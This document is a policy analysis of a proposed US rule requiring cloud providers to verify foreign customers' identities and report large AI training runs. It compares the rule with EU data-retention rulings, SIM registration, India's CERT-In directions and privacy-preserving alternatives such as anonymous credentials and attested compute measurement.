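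- They may have to keep everyone's IP addresses to fight serious crime, but for no longer than strictly necessary.
- They may have to keep everyone's traffic and location data only while the country faces a genuine threat to national security, and a court or another independent body must be able to review the order.

In a second *La Quadrature* judgment, in 2024, the Court let governments require storage of IP addresses to investigate ordinary crime as well. The law must guarantee a "genuinely watertight separation" between the addresses and other data, so that nobody can combine them into a picture of someone's private life.

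The 2020 judgment also covered hosting companies. French law made them keep data about their users, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow a government to impose such a duty generally and indiscriminately. This is probably the European ruling closest to a case about cloud customers.

American and European courts treat the storage of records differently. The US Supreme Court held in 1974 that making a bank keep records is not a search. Berthélémy and Lund (2026), in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention*, emphasise that for the EU court, storing the data interferes with privacy even if no official ever asks for it.

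### Retention after the rulings

General data retention remains common in Europe despite the rulings. Cullen International's *Update on national data retention laws in Europe* (2025) surveyed 18 countries and found that only Germany, the Netherlands and Romania had no retention rules in force. Nearly all the others still required general retention. Italian companies in effect keep traffic data for six years in case the police need it to investigate organised crime or terrorism. Belgium's law targets particular areas, but Berthélémy and Lund, who work for digital-rights groups, say its criteria cover almost the whole country.

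Governments have little evidence that storing these records works. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026) reports that law-enforcement bodies consulted in a 2020 study for the European Commission could not say in how many cases the data had been decisive. The first academic study of the question, published in 2026, compared 11 countries between 2000 and 2019. It found that crime fell a year or more after a retention law took effect, apparently because the laws deterred people rather than because the police arrested more of them. This is evidence for retention, but national crime rates have many causes, and a foreign intelligence service that attacks American networks is harder to deter than ordinary criminals.

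The evidence on how long to keep data is more useful for judging the cloud proposal. Figures that member states gave the Commission for a 2011 review suggested that about 90 percent of the data was at most six months old when police first requested it, and about 70 percent was at most three months old. This is partly because some countries required only six months' storage, and victims tend to discover hacking later than other crimes. Even so, the figures give little support for keeping a login record for eight years, which a provider would have to do if a foreign customer kept her account open for six.

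The Commission would like a new EU-wide data retention law. An expert group it co-chaired recommended covering service providers "of any kind" that could give access to electronic evidence, which would include cloud companies. TechRadar's *The EU prepares ground for wider data retention* lists VPN companies, hosting providers and cloud storage among the targets. The Commission planned to finish an impact assessment in early 2026 and perhaps publish a proposal by the middle of the year. *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026) reports that the assessment had still not appeared in July and that reservations from at least one influential member state had made a proposal less certain.

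Microsoft told the Commission that a retention duty should cover only basic subscriber details and traffic data that providers already hold, and that companies serving other businesses might need an exemption. This is much more cautious than its call for American cloud companies to screen AI customers. The two positions are compatible, since retention concerns everybody's communications and screening concerns customers Microsoft considers risky, but Microsoft evidently recognizes the drawbacks of broad mandates when it would have to comply with them in Europe.

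Germany has drafted a narrower law. In June 2026 its government sent parliament a bill that would make internet providers keep records for three months of which customer had which IP address (Nicolas 2026, in *Bundesregierung*). On 16 November the Piratenpartei, a small party that campaigns on digital rights, was still urging parliament to reject the bill (*Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht*, 2026).

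The Court may also relax its own rules. In September 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises it, proposed that countries could order blanket retention even of traffic and location data if they kept the categories of data strictly separate throughout. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026) notes that his opinion is not binding and that judgment will follow later. Berthélémy and Lund think the Court would give up protections it has built since 2014 if it followed him. Szpunar would still reject the Belgian law in the case, partly because it lets companies decide which data they need and extend the retention period themselves.

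### Europe's test applied to the cloud proposal

The EU court has no authority over an American regulation, but its test is useful for assessing the 2024 proposal because American courts have said little about when stored records become too intrusive.

The test starts with what each type of data reveals. The name, address and telephone number of the programmer in Nairobi are basic identity details, so the Court would probably let a government require their storage even to investigate ordinary crime. It is less clear whether the Court would allow this for a passport copy or a card number. The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court, took a similar view in *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), upholding a German law that requires buyers of prepaid SIM cards to identify themselves. It considered the interference real but limited, because the register held no information about anyone's calls.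 So two of the courts most protective of privacy would probably accept the core of an identity check.

The login log is more intrusive. It contains IP addresses with dates and times, and a provider would keep it together with a verified name and home address. Without a watertight separation between these data, the department could not justify the log on the basis of ordinary crime under the 2024 judgment.

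The next step is to weigh the department's purpose, which is to catch foreign hackers who attack American networks. Much of this hacking is serious crime and some of it threatens national security, so the Court would accept it as a reason to store IP addresses, even those of people who are not suspects. The log could therefore meet the Court's requirements up to this point.

The cloud proposal would almost certainly fail the necessity test. The Court annulled a directive that let countries require storage for up to two years from each communication. The cloud proposal requires storage until at least two years after the account ends. It also lets providers keep everything for longer, which is one of the faults Szpunar found in the Belgian law.

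To get access to the log, American officials would need a subpoena or a court order, depending on how judges resolve the dispute about the Stored Communications Act. A court order would satisfy the European test, but a prosecutor's subpoena probably would not, because the EU court held in 2021 that a prosecutor who directs an investigation is not independent enough to approve access to traffic data. Under the European test, officials would also have to tell the customer eventually, which American law does not require for these records.

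The training reports have a bigger problem at this step, because a provider would send them, including the login log, without anyone's approval and without later notice to the customer. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would count strongly in their favour, because it is objective, covers very few customers and has some connection with the danger. The Court could well accept the reports at that threshold if the department removed the login log and gave customers notice and a way to contest the reports. A threshold of 10²³ would be much harder to defend, because the reports would then describe ordinary researchers.

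### Compulsory SIM registration

Most countries already require an identity check to register a prepaid SIM card. In 2021 the GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators, counted 157 governments that required registration. Buyers typically show an identity document, and some countries also take fingerprints or a photograph. Britain, Canada and the United States were among the countries that did not require registration.

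Governments justify phone registration in much the same way as cloud identity checks. Kidnappers, extortionists and terrorists use anonymous phones, and a register lets the police put a name to a number. In a 2016 report, the GSMA said it knew of no empirical evidence that registration directly reduces crime. Its members have an interest in this conclusion because they pay for registration and lose customers when it is required, but supporters have not produced a convincing study showing that registration reduces crime.

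Mexico began registering phone users in 2009 to fight extortion and kidnapping, but gave up the register after about three years. According to GSMA, a review found that it had not helped to prevent, investigate or prosecute these crimes. In 2022 the Supreme Court struck down a second register, which would have included biometric data. Mexico nevertheless started a third registration drive in January 2026.

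False registration is a large part of the problem. Criminals can buy a SIM card that somebody else has registered, use a stolen document or pay a shop assistant to enter invented details. After the Philippines introduced registration in late 2022 to stop text-message scams, investigators told the Senate that they had registered SIM cards with a picture of a monkey. A cloud provider with a good verification company would reject such a picture, but would not necessarily detect a stolen photograph of a real passport.

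More than a hundred governments have adopted registration, some over a decade ago, and nobody seems to have shown a clear benefit. This doesn't prove that registration is useless. Countries often adopt it when crime is already rising, and usually alongside other measures, so comparing crime before and after could mislead in either direction. Registration could also help the police solve cases without changing the number of crimes.

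The evidence that registration excludes people is stronger, because governments announce how many lines they cut off. In April 2022 Nigeria barred outgoing calls from more than 70 million SIM cards whose owners had not linked them to a national identity number. Many of these cards were probably spares or belonged to people who registered later, so far fewer people must have lost service for long. Still, the order interrupted service for a very large number of customers who had mostly done nothing wrong. Operators had good reason to comply. In 2015 Nigeria had fined one of them, MTN, $5.2 billion for failing to disconnect about five million improperly registered cards, though it later reduced the fine.

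Cloud identity checks would exclude far fewer people than SIM registration does, because most people need a phone and few need a server. The programmer in Nairobi has already lost some anonymity because Kenya requires SIM registration, so the phone number she gives a cloud provider leads to a record with her name. The 2024 proposal would make her identity easier for American officials to get, even if it only required information her phone company already has. They would have to ask the Kenyan authorities for the phone company's record, but they could reach the file created under the proposal directly.

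### India's rules for cloud and VPN companies

India's identity rules for cloud customers, in place since 2022, are the closest working precedent for the American proposal. CERT-In, the national cyber-security agency, issued them on 28 April that year in its *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022). They apply to data centres and to companies that provide cloud services, virtual private servers or VPNs.

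These companies must record each customer's:

- validated name, address and contact numbers;
- email address, and the IP address and time at registration;
- dates of hire and the IP addresses that the company assigned to the customer;
- purpose in hiring the service;
- "ownership pattern".

They must keep this information for at least five years after the customer leaves. CERT-In can order information in a format it chooses, "up to and including near real-time". The directions do not mention a court.

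India's rules cover more people than the American proposal does. They make no exception for Indian citizens, so all customers have to identify themselves rather than prove that they are exempt. They also require customers to state their purpose, which the American proposal does not. An honest customer who writes "training a language model" tells CERT-In something about her plans, but a hacker will give a false purpose.

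India's rules are milder in one respect, because they let providers delete records of a customer's activity sooner than the American proposal would. The identity file need only contain the IP address and time of the customer's registration, plus the IP addresses the provider assigned to her. A separate clause requires companies to keep logs of all their computer systems, which would normally include later logins, for a rolling 180 days. Suppose a customer opens an account on 1 March 2027 and closes it on 1 March 2033. An Indian provider must keep her identity details until March 2038, but it may delete the record of her first day's activity at the end of August 2027. If she were a foreign customer under the American proposal, the provider would have to keep both her identity details and the record of her first login until March 2035.

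The law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan pointed out in *Analyzing the new CERT-In directions* that the directions do not explain how a company should validate a name or make clear whether they cover providers with no servers in India. The digital-rights group SFLC.in argued that CERT-In had exceeded its legal powers. The Quint reported that breaking the rules could bring a year in prison, a fine of 100,000 rupees (about $1,300 at the time), or both. Parliament raised the maximum fine to ten million rupees in 2023.

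CERT-In gave small firms more time to comply, and gave cloud and VPN companies until 25 September 2022 to start validating customers' details, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *CERT-In extends timelines for enforcement of Cyber Security Directions* (2022). By then several large VPN companies had decided to leave India. ExpressVPN removed its servers there in June, and Surfshark, NordVPN and Proton VPN also withdrew theirs. These companies advertise that they keep no logs of users' activity, so they could hardly start a customer register without damaging their business.

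Their customers lost little, because the companies set up servers in other countries that give users an Indian IP address, so they could still appear to be in India. Indian investigators lost more, because the servers were now outside the country. This supports the Internet Infrastructure Coalition's prediction that identity checks would push some customers to foreign companies, but only for services that sell anonymity. The large American cloud companies stayed and have since announced big investments in India. A rule like India's does not seem to give a customer who needs thousands of AI chips a reason to go elsewhere.

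Much less is known about enforcement. There are no well-known prosecutions of cloud companies for failing to keep a customer register. Around the start of 2025 Apple and Google removed several VPN apps from their Indian stores, and TechCrunch reported that this followed an order from the Home Ministry. SnTHostings, a small hosting company, challenged the directions in the Delhi High Court in 2022 with help from the Internet Freedom Foundation, but the court does not seem to have issued a final ruling.

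CERT-In has not published figures on how often it asked for customer records or how many attackers it identified. Outsiders have no easy way to find out, because the government exempted CERT-In from India's freedom-of-information law in November 2023. CERT-In recorded about 1.4 million security incidents in 2022 and two million in 2024, but the rise doesn't show that the directions failed. They also required companies to report incidents within six hours, and a reporting duty produces more reports. After four years, other governments can therefore learn something from India about how companies react to such rules, but almost nothing about whether the rules catch hackers.

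EFF (2025) gives European examples of how such data can come to be used over time. Swedish enforcement authorities sought access to internet providers' stored IP logs for ordinary copyright disputes, and an Irish police officer used the retention system to get a former partner's phone records. EFF also mentions British councils that used powers meant for serious crime to investigate littering and dog fouling, although in some well-known British cases officials followed people in the street rather than using stored records.

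China requires more than India does. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, makes companies that provide internet access, domain names or online publishing services obtain each customer's real identity, and forbids them to serve anyone who refuses. Chinese hosting companies also help register website owners with the authorities. A cloud identity rule in the United States, even one less strict than China's, would make it harder for American officials to object to such registers abroad.

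### When intruders use the government's way in

Data that a company keeps for officials can also reach unauthorized people. The largest recent example involves American telephone companies, which federal law has required since 1994 to build their networks so that officials with a court order can listen to a suspect's calls. In 2024 American officials discovered that Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers linked to the Chinese government, had broken into several of these companies.

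In November 2024 the FBI and the cyber-security agency CISA said that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and listened to the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The agencies said the hackers had also copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. A foreign spy service can use such information to learn which of its agents the Americans are watching.

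The hackers seem to have got in mainly through known flaws in network equipment and stolen passwords. Public accounts do not show that they entered through the wiretap systems. Telephone companies would also hold many call records for billing even if no law required it. But the wiretap systems built for officials made the intrusion worse because they gathered especially sensitive information in a predictable place. In a clearer case of intruders exploiting such systems, unknown hackers secretly switched on interception functions in Vodafone Greece's exchanges in 2004 and 2005 and used them to tap about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's.

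Under the 2024 cloud proposal, providers would have answered legal process much as they do now, with no new way to listen to customers, so the comparison with wiretaps is limited. It fits the training reports better. If the reports were collected in one Commerce Department system, a foreign intelligence service that got into it could learn which companies were about to train large models, when, on which chips and how they protected the results. The identity files would be more scattered, but a list of a hosting company's customers with home addresses would interest any government looking for its exiles. India's provision for near real-time information carries the risk most similar to that of wiretaps, if companies build permanent connections to comply with it.

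### Cloud, bank and telecom rules side by side

| | 2024 US cloud proposal | US banks | EU telephone and internet companies | India's cloud directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Foreign customers and owners; Americans checked so as to exempt them | All account holders | In most countries, all users | All customers |
| Data collected | Identity, payment details, log of each login | Identity, transactions | Identity, calls and connections, often location | Identity, ownership, purpose, assigned IP addresses; system logs |
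| Identity records kept | At least two years after the account ends | Five years after the account closes | Varies; in Germany, one year after the service ends | At least five years after the customer leaves |
| Activity records kept | As long as the identity records | Mostly five years from the transaction | Often a year from the communication | 180 days from the entry |
| Reports without a request | Foreigners' large training runs | Large cash payments, suspicious transactions | None under the retention rules | Security incidents, with logs |
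| Legal process for other records | Subpoena, court order or warrant | Usually a subpoena | For traffic data, usually a court's approval | An order from CERT-In |
| Notice to the customer | Not required for account records | Often for federal requests; never for suspicious activity reports | Required by the EU court once it is safe | None in the directions |

The most important difference is how long companies keep activity records. Banks, European telecom companies and Indian cloud companies may all have to keep a customer's identity for years after she leaves, but the retention period for a payment, a call or a log entry generally starts when it happens. The American cloud proposal is the exception, because it would start the retention period for every login only when the account ends.

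The other major difference is what data reaches the government without a request. Under European retention rules, companies keep the data until officials ask about someone, while the bank system sends the government millions of reports. The cloud proposal would be closer to the European rules if its compute threshold were high, and closer to the bank system if it were low.

Supporters of cloud identity checks can fairly say that two years is a short time to keep a name and address compared with how long banks and Indian cloud companies must keep them. If the department had counted the retention period for each login record from the day of the login, the proposal's storage rules would have been among the milder ones in the table.

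## Ways to check compute with less personal data

Starting the retention period at each login would be a small change to the 2024 proposal. Other designs would collect less personal data or replace a name with proof of a single fact. Most of them suit only one of the two purposes of identity checks: tracing hackers, who need one cheap server, or finding out who trains the largest AI models.

### Checking only the largest customers

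A threshold-only scheme like the one Egan and Heim proposed would exempt nearly all cloud customers, including hackers, but the few above the threshold might have to disclose more than under the 2024 proposal. Egan and Heim's list of possible requirements includes the date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identification number of a company's owners and key personnel. A provider deciding whether to report a company as high-risk might also have to consider whether a director or senior manager is affiliated with a research institution in a "country of concern", so a director's visiting research post in Beijing could count against the company.

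Egan and Heim also suggest a tiered system, with "light touch" identity checks for all cloud customers and full checks for the largest. That would give up much of the privacy that the threshold protects.

The usual objection to a threshold is that customers will split their work to stay below it, as bank customers split cash deposits to avoid the $10,000 report. Splitting a training run among several accounts at one provider is hard to hide, because the chips have to keep exchanging results and the provider can see the traffic. Splitting it among companies is easier to hide, but it is also more difficult because links between data centres are much slower than those inside one. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on machines across three continents, using about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶.

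According to Morrison Foerster, the 2026 export rule counts chips across linked data centres. This addresses an operator that spreads its chips over several sites, but probably not a customer who rents from unrelated operators.

Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. In one version, each company scrambles its customers' identifiers with a secret key and sends them to the other, which scrambles them again with its own key. The order of the keys doesn't affect the result, so a customer on both lists ends up with the same scrambled identifier on each. Neither company can unscramble the entries that don't match.

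The method only works if both companies hold the same reliable identifier, such as a tax number, for customers still below the threshold, who are the people it is supposed to spare from identity checks. A second, lower threshold would reduce this problem. If providers compared only customers who had used at least 10²⁵ operations, which costs about $14 million, anyone hiding a run of 10²⁶ would have to split it among more than ten providers, and no student would be on the lists.

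Shell companies with different tax numbers would still pass. Egan and Heim suggest that government investigators make spot checks, which is realistic when there are only a few dozen customers to check.

### Deleting more, and sooner

The 2024 proposal lets providers delete the image of a passport once they have checked it. A final rule could require deletion, as Texas does for age checks on pornography sites. Investigators would still have a verified name, but anyone who stole the provider's records would not get passport images.

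If providers kept no copies of identity documents, nobody could examine a document again if it turned out to be forged. It would also be harder to catch a provider that had approved everybody without checking their documents. Providers could keep images for thirty days so that an auditor can inspect a sample. An auditor could also submit test applications with forged documents, which would probably test the check better than inspecting old scans.

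Deleting login records earlier would remove more data. The programmer who logged in every working day for six years would leave about 1,500 entries under the 2024 proposal. With a rolling limit of 180 days, like the one India applies to system logs, the provider would hold about 130 at any time.

How long investigators need the log depends on how late victims notice an attack. The security company Mandiant reported a median of 11 days before detection for the intrusions it investigated in 2024, but skilled spies stay hidden far longer. In the SolarWinds case, about nine months passed between the first malicious software updates and their discovery. Keeping each login record for one year would have covered that period, and investigators who suspect a particular account can already order the provider to preserve its data. A one-year limit seems a better compromise than keeping every login until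 two years after the account ends.

An expiry date for the whole rule would require the government to show that the rule works. Under the 2024 proposal, "special measures" would lapse after a year unless extended, but the identification program would continue indefinitely. Congress or the department could make the program expire after, say, four years unless officials published how often they had requested the records and how many attackers they had identified.

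Letting the rule expire wouldn't delete the data already collected. FinCEN kept the reports in its register of company owners after most companies no longer had to file, so an expiry clause should also set a deadline for providers and their verification companies to destroy their records. Providers would object to building an expensive system for a rule that might expire. Congress also tends to renew expiring powers at the last minute, often with little change.

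### Leaving the records with the provider

Under another design, the provider would identify its customers but give their records to officials only in response to a subpoena, court order or warrant. This would remove the compelled reports in § 7.308 and their conflict with the Stored Communications Act. SIIA (2024), a software trade association whose members include cloud companies, asked the department to say explicitly that the Act's legal process applies.

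SIIA also argued that the login log would be illegal, because federal law requires a court order to install a "pen register", a device that records where communications come from or go to. The argument is weaker than SIIA suggests, because the statute has exceptions for providers that are protecting their service from abuse or have the user's consent. Most cloud companies could probably rely on one of these exceptions.

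Officials tracing hackers can get most of what they need through legal process. NSTAC (2023) is a report on the abuse of American servers by a committee of industry executives that advises the president on telecommunications security. Law-enforcement officials who spoke to the committee during drafting considered their ability to compel evidence from providers in the United States a significant benefit.

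They complained that attackers can set up a server, use it and abandon it before an agent has the paperwork. A faster court procedure would help with that. But when a foreign reseller holds the customer's details, investigators may have to go through another government, and in some countries they have no way to ask. An American provider can't solve this problem with its own records, which is a reasonable argument for making resellers' records available through the American company.

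Some officials went further and suggested that hosting companies file suspicious activity reports, as banks do. NSTAC's draft notes that nobody explained what the reports would contain, what would trigger them or which agency would read them. It also points out that banks can see what a transaction is, while infrastructure companies generally can't see their customers' content.

Legal process is a poor fit for finding AI developers, because officials must already know whom to ask about. A provider could instead file a notice reporting only that a foreign customer had crossed 10²⁶ operations, without naming the customer. The department would then have to persuade a judge that it needed the customer's identity. This would probably avoid much of the legal conflict, although a court might still treat the notice as a customer record. Officials would also receive little privacy-sensitive data,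 but they could often guess the name because so few developers operate at that scale.

### Taking the customer's word

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked the department to let providers rely on what customers tell them, as long as the providers' terms allow them to suspend customers they have reason to believe are breaking the law.

- Mass-market products, aimed and priced at individuals and small businesses, would need no identity check.
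- For other products, a US internet address, a US billing address or the customer's own statement would each be enough to treat somebody as American.
- The provider could accept a foreign individual's statement of who she is unless it had specific reasons to think it false.
- For a foreign company, the provider would satisfy the rule on owners by asking at least twice around the time of sign-up and then once a year, even if the company never answered.

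This would remove nearly all the new personal data and nearly all the obstacles to hackers. Most of the cheap virtual servers that attackers rent would be exempt because they are mass-market products. For services that aren't exempt, an attacker in another country could use a VPN to get an American internet address. The coalition may not consider this a great loss, since it believes identity checks don't work, but its plan is closer to having no identity rule than to having a lighter one.

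Self-certification is more convincing for AI training. The coalition proposes that a customer state whether her model meets the government's technical conditions and that the provider be allowed to rely on her answer. The customer knows what she is training, and the provider can check her answer against the bill. If the compute she was billed for could perform at most 5 × 10²⁵ operations, her run at that provider can't have reached 10²⁶. The provider needs to ask further questions only of customers who were billed for enough compute for a reportable run.

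SIIA similarly asked that a report depend only on technical criteria the provider can see. It wrote that these are normally limited to the amount of computing capacity and the type of infrastructure.

The coalition cites as a precedent the federal captioning rules for television, which let companies that distribute programmes rely on programme makers' certificates unless they knew or should have known that a certificate was false. The same exception would keep a cloud company from ignoring an implausible answer. Customers would take on a new risk, because a developer who misunderstood a complicated definition would have signed a false statement. A simple threshold based on the number of computing operations would make that mistake less likely.

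### Monitoring behaviour instead of checking passports

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) offers its own alternative to identity checks, an exemption for providers with an abuse-deterrence program (§ 7.306). Such a provider would list red flags, watch its accounts for them and respond. Responses could range from contacting the customer to closing the account and notifying the police.

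Many providers already do much of this. According to NSTAC, some refuse an account when the mailing address doesn't match the location of the internet connection or the telephone number. Some limit how much computing a new customer can use until it has built trust. Others train software on past cases of fraud to give each customer a score, and scan metadata, payment history and usage for anomalies.

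The exemption therefore trades identity data for data about behaviour. The programmer in Nairobi would not have to show her passport, but the provider would watch how she used her server and might count it against her if she travelled or paid in an unusual way. This is probably a good trade for most honest customers, since providers would monitor accounts under either system. It is worse for people whose lawful behaviour looks strange, such as an exile who connects through several countries to hide from her government.

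The exemption would also remove some protections. The identification program requires providers to guard records against theft and limit employees' access to them, and an exempt provider would not have to meet that requirement. Section 7.306 itself does not limit how long a provider keeps its behavioural data or what else it does with the data.

The U.S. Department of Commerce would count it in a provider's favour if the provider voluntarily gave law enforcement forensic information for investigations of identified attacks. The Stored Communications Act would still apply, because the text covers only cooperation "consistent with otherwise applicable law". But before granting an exemption, the department would consult the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security, whose agencies have the most use for the data. It could also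 revoke the exemption at any time. A provider in that position might hesitate to contest a doubtful subpoena.

The strongest supporters of this route want it to become the norm. The Institute for Security and Technology argued in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024) that attackers could use American front men or invent American identities, and that identity checks would be a "mere inconvenience" to sophisticated foreign governments. It asked for published minimum standards, time to set up a program and a fair procedure before the department revoked an exemption. A fair procedure would also protect customers, because a provider that can't lose its exemption overnight has less reason to please investigators.

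The department would also count membership of a consortium that shares information about attacks. *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* (Kelly and Saade, 2025), written for the institute, describes how one might operate. The consortium would start with American cloud companies, then admit reputable foreign ones and later cybersecurity firms. Kelly and Saade advise against making government agencies standing members. That would keep officials out of the daily exchange of data, though any member could still report to them.

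Kelly and Saade recommend federated learning, which lets providers train a detection model together without pooling their data. Each provider trains a copy of the model on its own accounts and sends only the changes to the model to a coordinator. The coordinator combines the changes and sends back an improved model. A small provider could then recognise an attack that only the largest providers had seen before.

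Customers' raw records never leave their provider, but the model changes that providers share can leak some information, and researchers have reconstructed pieces of training data from such changes. The method could also spread mistakes. If several large providers wrongly treat relays for evading censorship as suspicious, every member's model may learn to do the same.

Microsoft paid for part of the study, and the working group consisted mainly of cloud providers, so its preference for the industry's existing methods is unsurprising. Kelly and Saade acknowledge that attackers' accounts may sit idle for long periods or behave normally. They also acknowledge that resellers usually can't see what their customers do, so the company that owns the machines would need to monitor for them.

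### Proving a fact without giving a name

An anonymous credential lets people prove a statement about themselves, such as that they are not on a sanctions list, without revealing who they are. Cryptographers have worked on the idea since the 1980s. An issuer vouches for the statement, a holder keeps the credential, and a verifier checks whether the statement is true.

In the Nairobi example, the issuer could be the programmer's bank, which has already checked her identity. The bank compares her name with the American sanctions list and rules out any false match with a namesake. It then sends her phone a digitally signed credential containing her name, her country and the result of the check.

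When the customer opens a cloud account, the provider asks for proof that she isn't on the list. Her phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that she holds a credential with a valid signature from an approved bank and that the credential contains the right result. The provider learns nothing else, not even her name or the signature, which could otherwise serve as a serial number.

The bank knows who she is and that she asked for a credential. In a well-designed system, the bank doesn't learn where she uses the credential, because the provider can check the proof without contacting the bank. But if only cloud companies ask for this credential, the bank can infer from her request that she probably plans to use a cloud service.

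Sanctions lists change, so the bank must be able to cancel a credential. It could publish the serial numbers of cancelled credentials, but the programmer would have to show her number to providers, who could use it to track her. A better method lets her phone prove that her number is not among the cancelled ones without revealing it. The simplest solution is a credential that expires after a week and renews automatically, although someone newly added to a sanctions list could keep using an old credential for up to seven days.

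The credential can also produce a pseudonym that stays the same at one provider but differs between providers. A provider could use it to keep out someone it had banned, without storing their photograph or card number. The pseudonym would not help detect customers who split work between providers, because their pseudonyms wouldn't match.

Large systems already use parts of this technology. Since 2022, Apple devices have been able to give websites anonymous tokens showing that a request comes from a genuine device. Google added zero-knowledge proofs of age to its phone wallet in 2025. Google researchers Frigo and shelat reported in *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* (2024) that a phone could produce such a proof from a standard digital identity document in about 1.2 seconds.

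The largest identity project is the EU's digital wallet, which every member state must offer by the end of 2026. It lets people show one detail from a document and hide the rest. But in the basic format, the document carries a signature that two companies could compare to recognise the same person. A group of cryptographers criticised the design for this in 2024. Issuing many single-use copies of each document reduces the problem.

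No large cloud provider seems to accept anonymous credentials in place of an identity check. The 2024 proposal would allow little use of them, because it requires a foreign customer's name and address whatever else she can prove. Someone without identity papers or a bank account would also have no issuer to vouch for her.

The method may suit the 2026 export rule better. A company register could certify that neither a customer nor its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a listed country, so the data centre wouldn't need to know the shareholders' names. The Bureau of Industry and Security has not said that this would count as "robust due diligence", so a cautious operator would probably still ask for the names.

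### Measuring a training run without reading it

Confidential computing protects a customer's code and data from the company that owns the machine. The processor encrypts them in memory and decrypts them only inside a protected area that the company can't read. Nvidia introduced this on its AI chips with the H100, and several large cloud companies sell it.

The same hardware can produce evidence about what is running, a process called attestation. Nvidia builds a secret key into each chip and vouches for the matching public key. When the chip starts, it computes a fingerprint of its basic software and signs that fingerprint, so an outsider can check that a genuine chip is running approved software.

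A measuring program inside the protected area could count a job's operations and sign the total. The provider would pass on the signed total, such as 3 × 10²⁵ operations for a training run, without anyone having to see the code or data. To stop a developer from presenting one long run as several short ones, the program would also have to record which saved version of the model each stage started from.

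Billing records already show the most computing a customer could have done, so the main benefit of measuring workloads would be to clear customers of suspicion. A company that uses 5,000 chips to answer users' questions could prove that it wasn't training a large model, and it wouldn't have to explain its business to the provider or answer intrusive questions about its model. The measurement would not identify the customer, and it would be useless against a hacker using an ordinary server.

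Researchers have demonstrated some of the parts. The classifiers tested in 2026 by Rahman and Tajdari and by Gargiulo and Kulp can recognise training, but they don't produce a signed total. No one seems to have published a demonstration of an attested count for a commercial training run across thousands of chips.

Speed is one obstacle. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) found that training across four H100s took about eight times as long on average with protection on, because the chips had to encrypt everything they exchanged. Nvidia says its newer Blackwell chips run at nearly full speed when protected.

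Purely cryptographic methods, which would not require trusting the chip, are much further from practical use. In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues published a method for proving that a developer had trained a model correctly without revealing the data. Proving a single training step took 15 minutes for a model with 10 million parameters. Leading models have at least tens of thousands of times as many parameters and take a very large number of steps to train.

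Attackers can also target the hardware. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company described TEE.fail, a device that costs under $1,000 and sits between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract attestation keys from protected Intel and AMD systems, and showed that an attacker could then make unprotected work on Nvidia chips appear protected.

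The attack requires physical access to the server, which a customer who rents by the hour doesn't have, so an attested count could still be good evidence against a dishonest customer. It is weaker evidence about a company that trains models on its own machines, because the data centre's owner has physical access. For the same reason, customers can't be certain that their provider can't read their data.

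### When investigators need a name

One objection is that these designs can protect criminals. If someone attacks a hospital from a rented server and the provider can say only that the customer proved she was not on a sanctions list, the police won't know whom to arrest or question. They may also need a name to warn an innocent customer whose account the attacker has taken over.

| Design | Could investigators get a verified name after an attack? | Could officials discover an unknown AI developer? |
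|---|---|---|
| Checks only above a high threshold | Not for ordinary servers | Yes, if the provider must report |
| Deleting documents and old logins sooner | Yes, until the record expires | No change |
| Release only through legal process | Yes | Only with a notice that leaves out the name |
| Self-certification | No, only the name the customer gave | Yes, if the customer is honest or the bill contradicts her |
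| Abuse-deterrence program | Usually only the name the customer gave | Yes, because § 7.308 still applies |
| Anonymous credential | Only if somebody can reveal it | No |
| Attested measurement | No | It shows the size of a run, not who is behind it |

The objection is right about investigating hackers, but how much it matters depends on how often the verified name would be genuine. SIIA expected attackers to give false identities, which could send investigators after the wrong person. In a passage of its final report that the Internet Infrastructure Coalition quotes, NSTAC concluded that collecting foreign customers' identity details "would be unlikely to decrease" the abuse of American servers. The committee's members come from the industry that would bear the cost, but nobody has produced figures that contradict its conclusion. Verified names would probably help most against careless criminals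 and least against foreign intelligence services.

Anonymous credentials can still let investigators identify a customer. Her phone could give the provider her name in encrypted form, along with proof that it matches the name in her credential. A separate organisation could hold the key and decrypt the name only if a court ordered it to. Investigators would get the same name as from a passport check, but a thief who broke into the provider's systems would be unable to read it. The key could expose every customer at once if somebody stole it or a government demanded it. Splitting it between two organisations in different countries would reduce that risk but slow down lawful requests.

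Officials can do much of their work on AI training without knowing any individual's name. To enforce a limit on Chinese companies' access, they need to know where a customer's parent company is headquartered. To follow the pace of AI development, they need the number and size of large training runs. To inspect a developer or discuss a risk with it, they would need only the names of the company and a contact person, not its engineers' login records.
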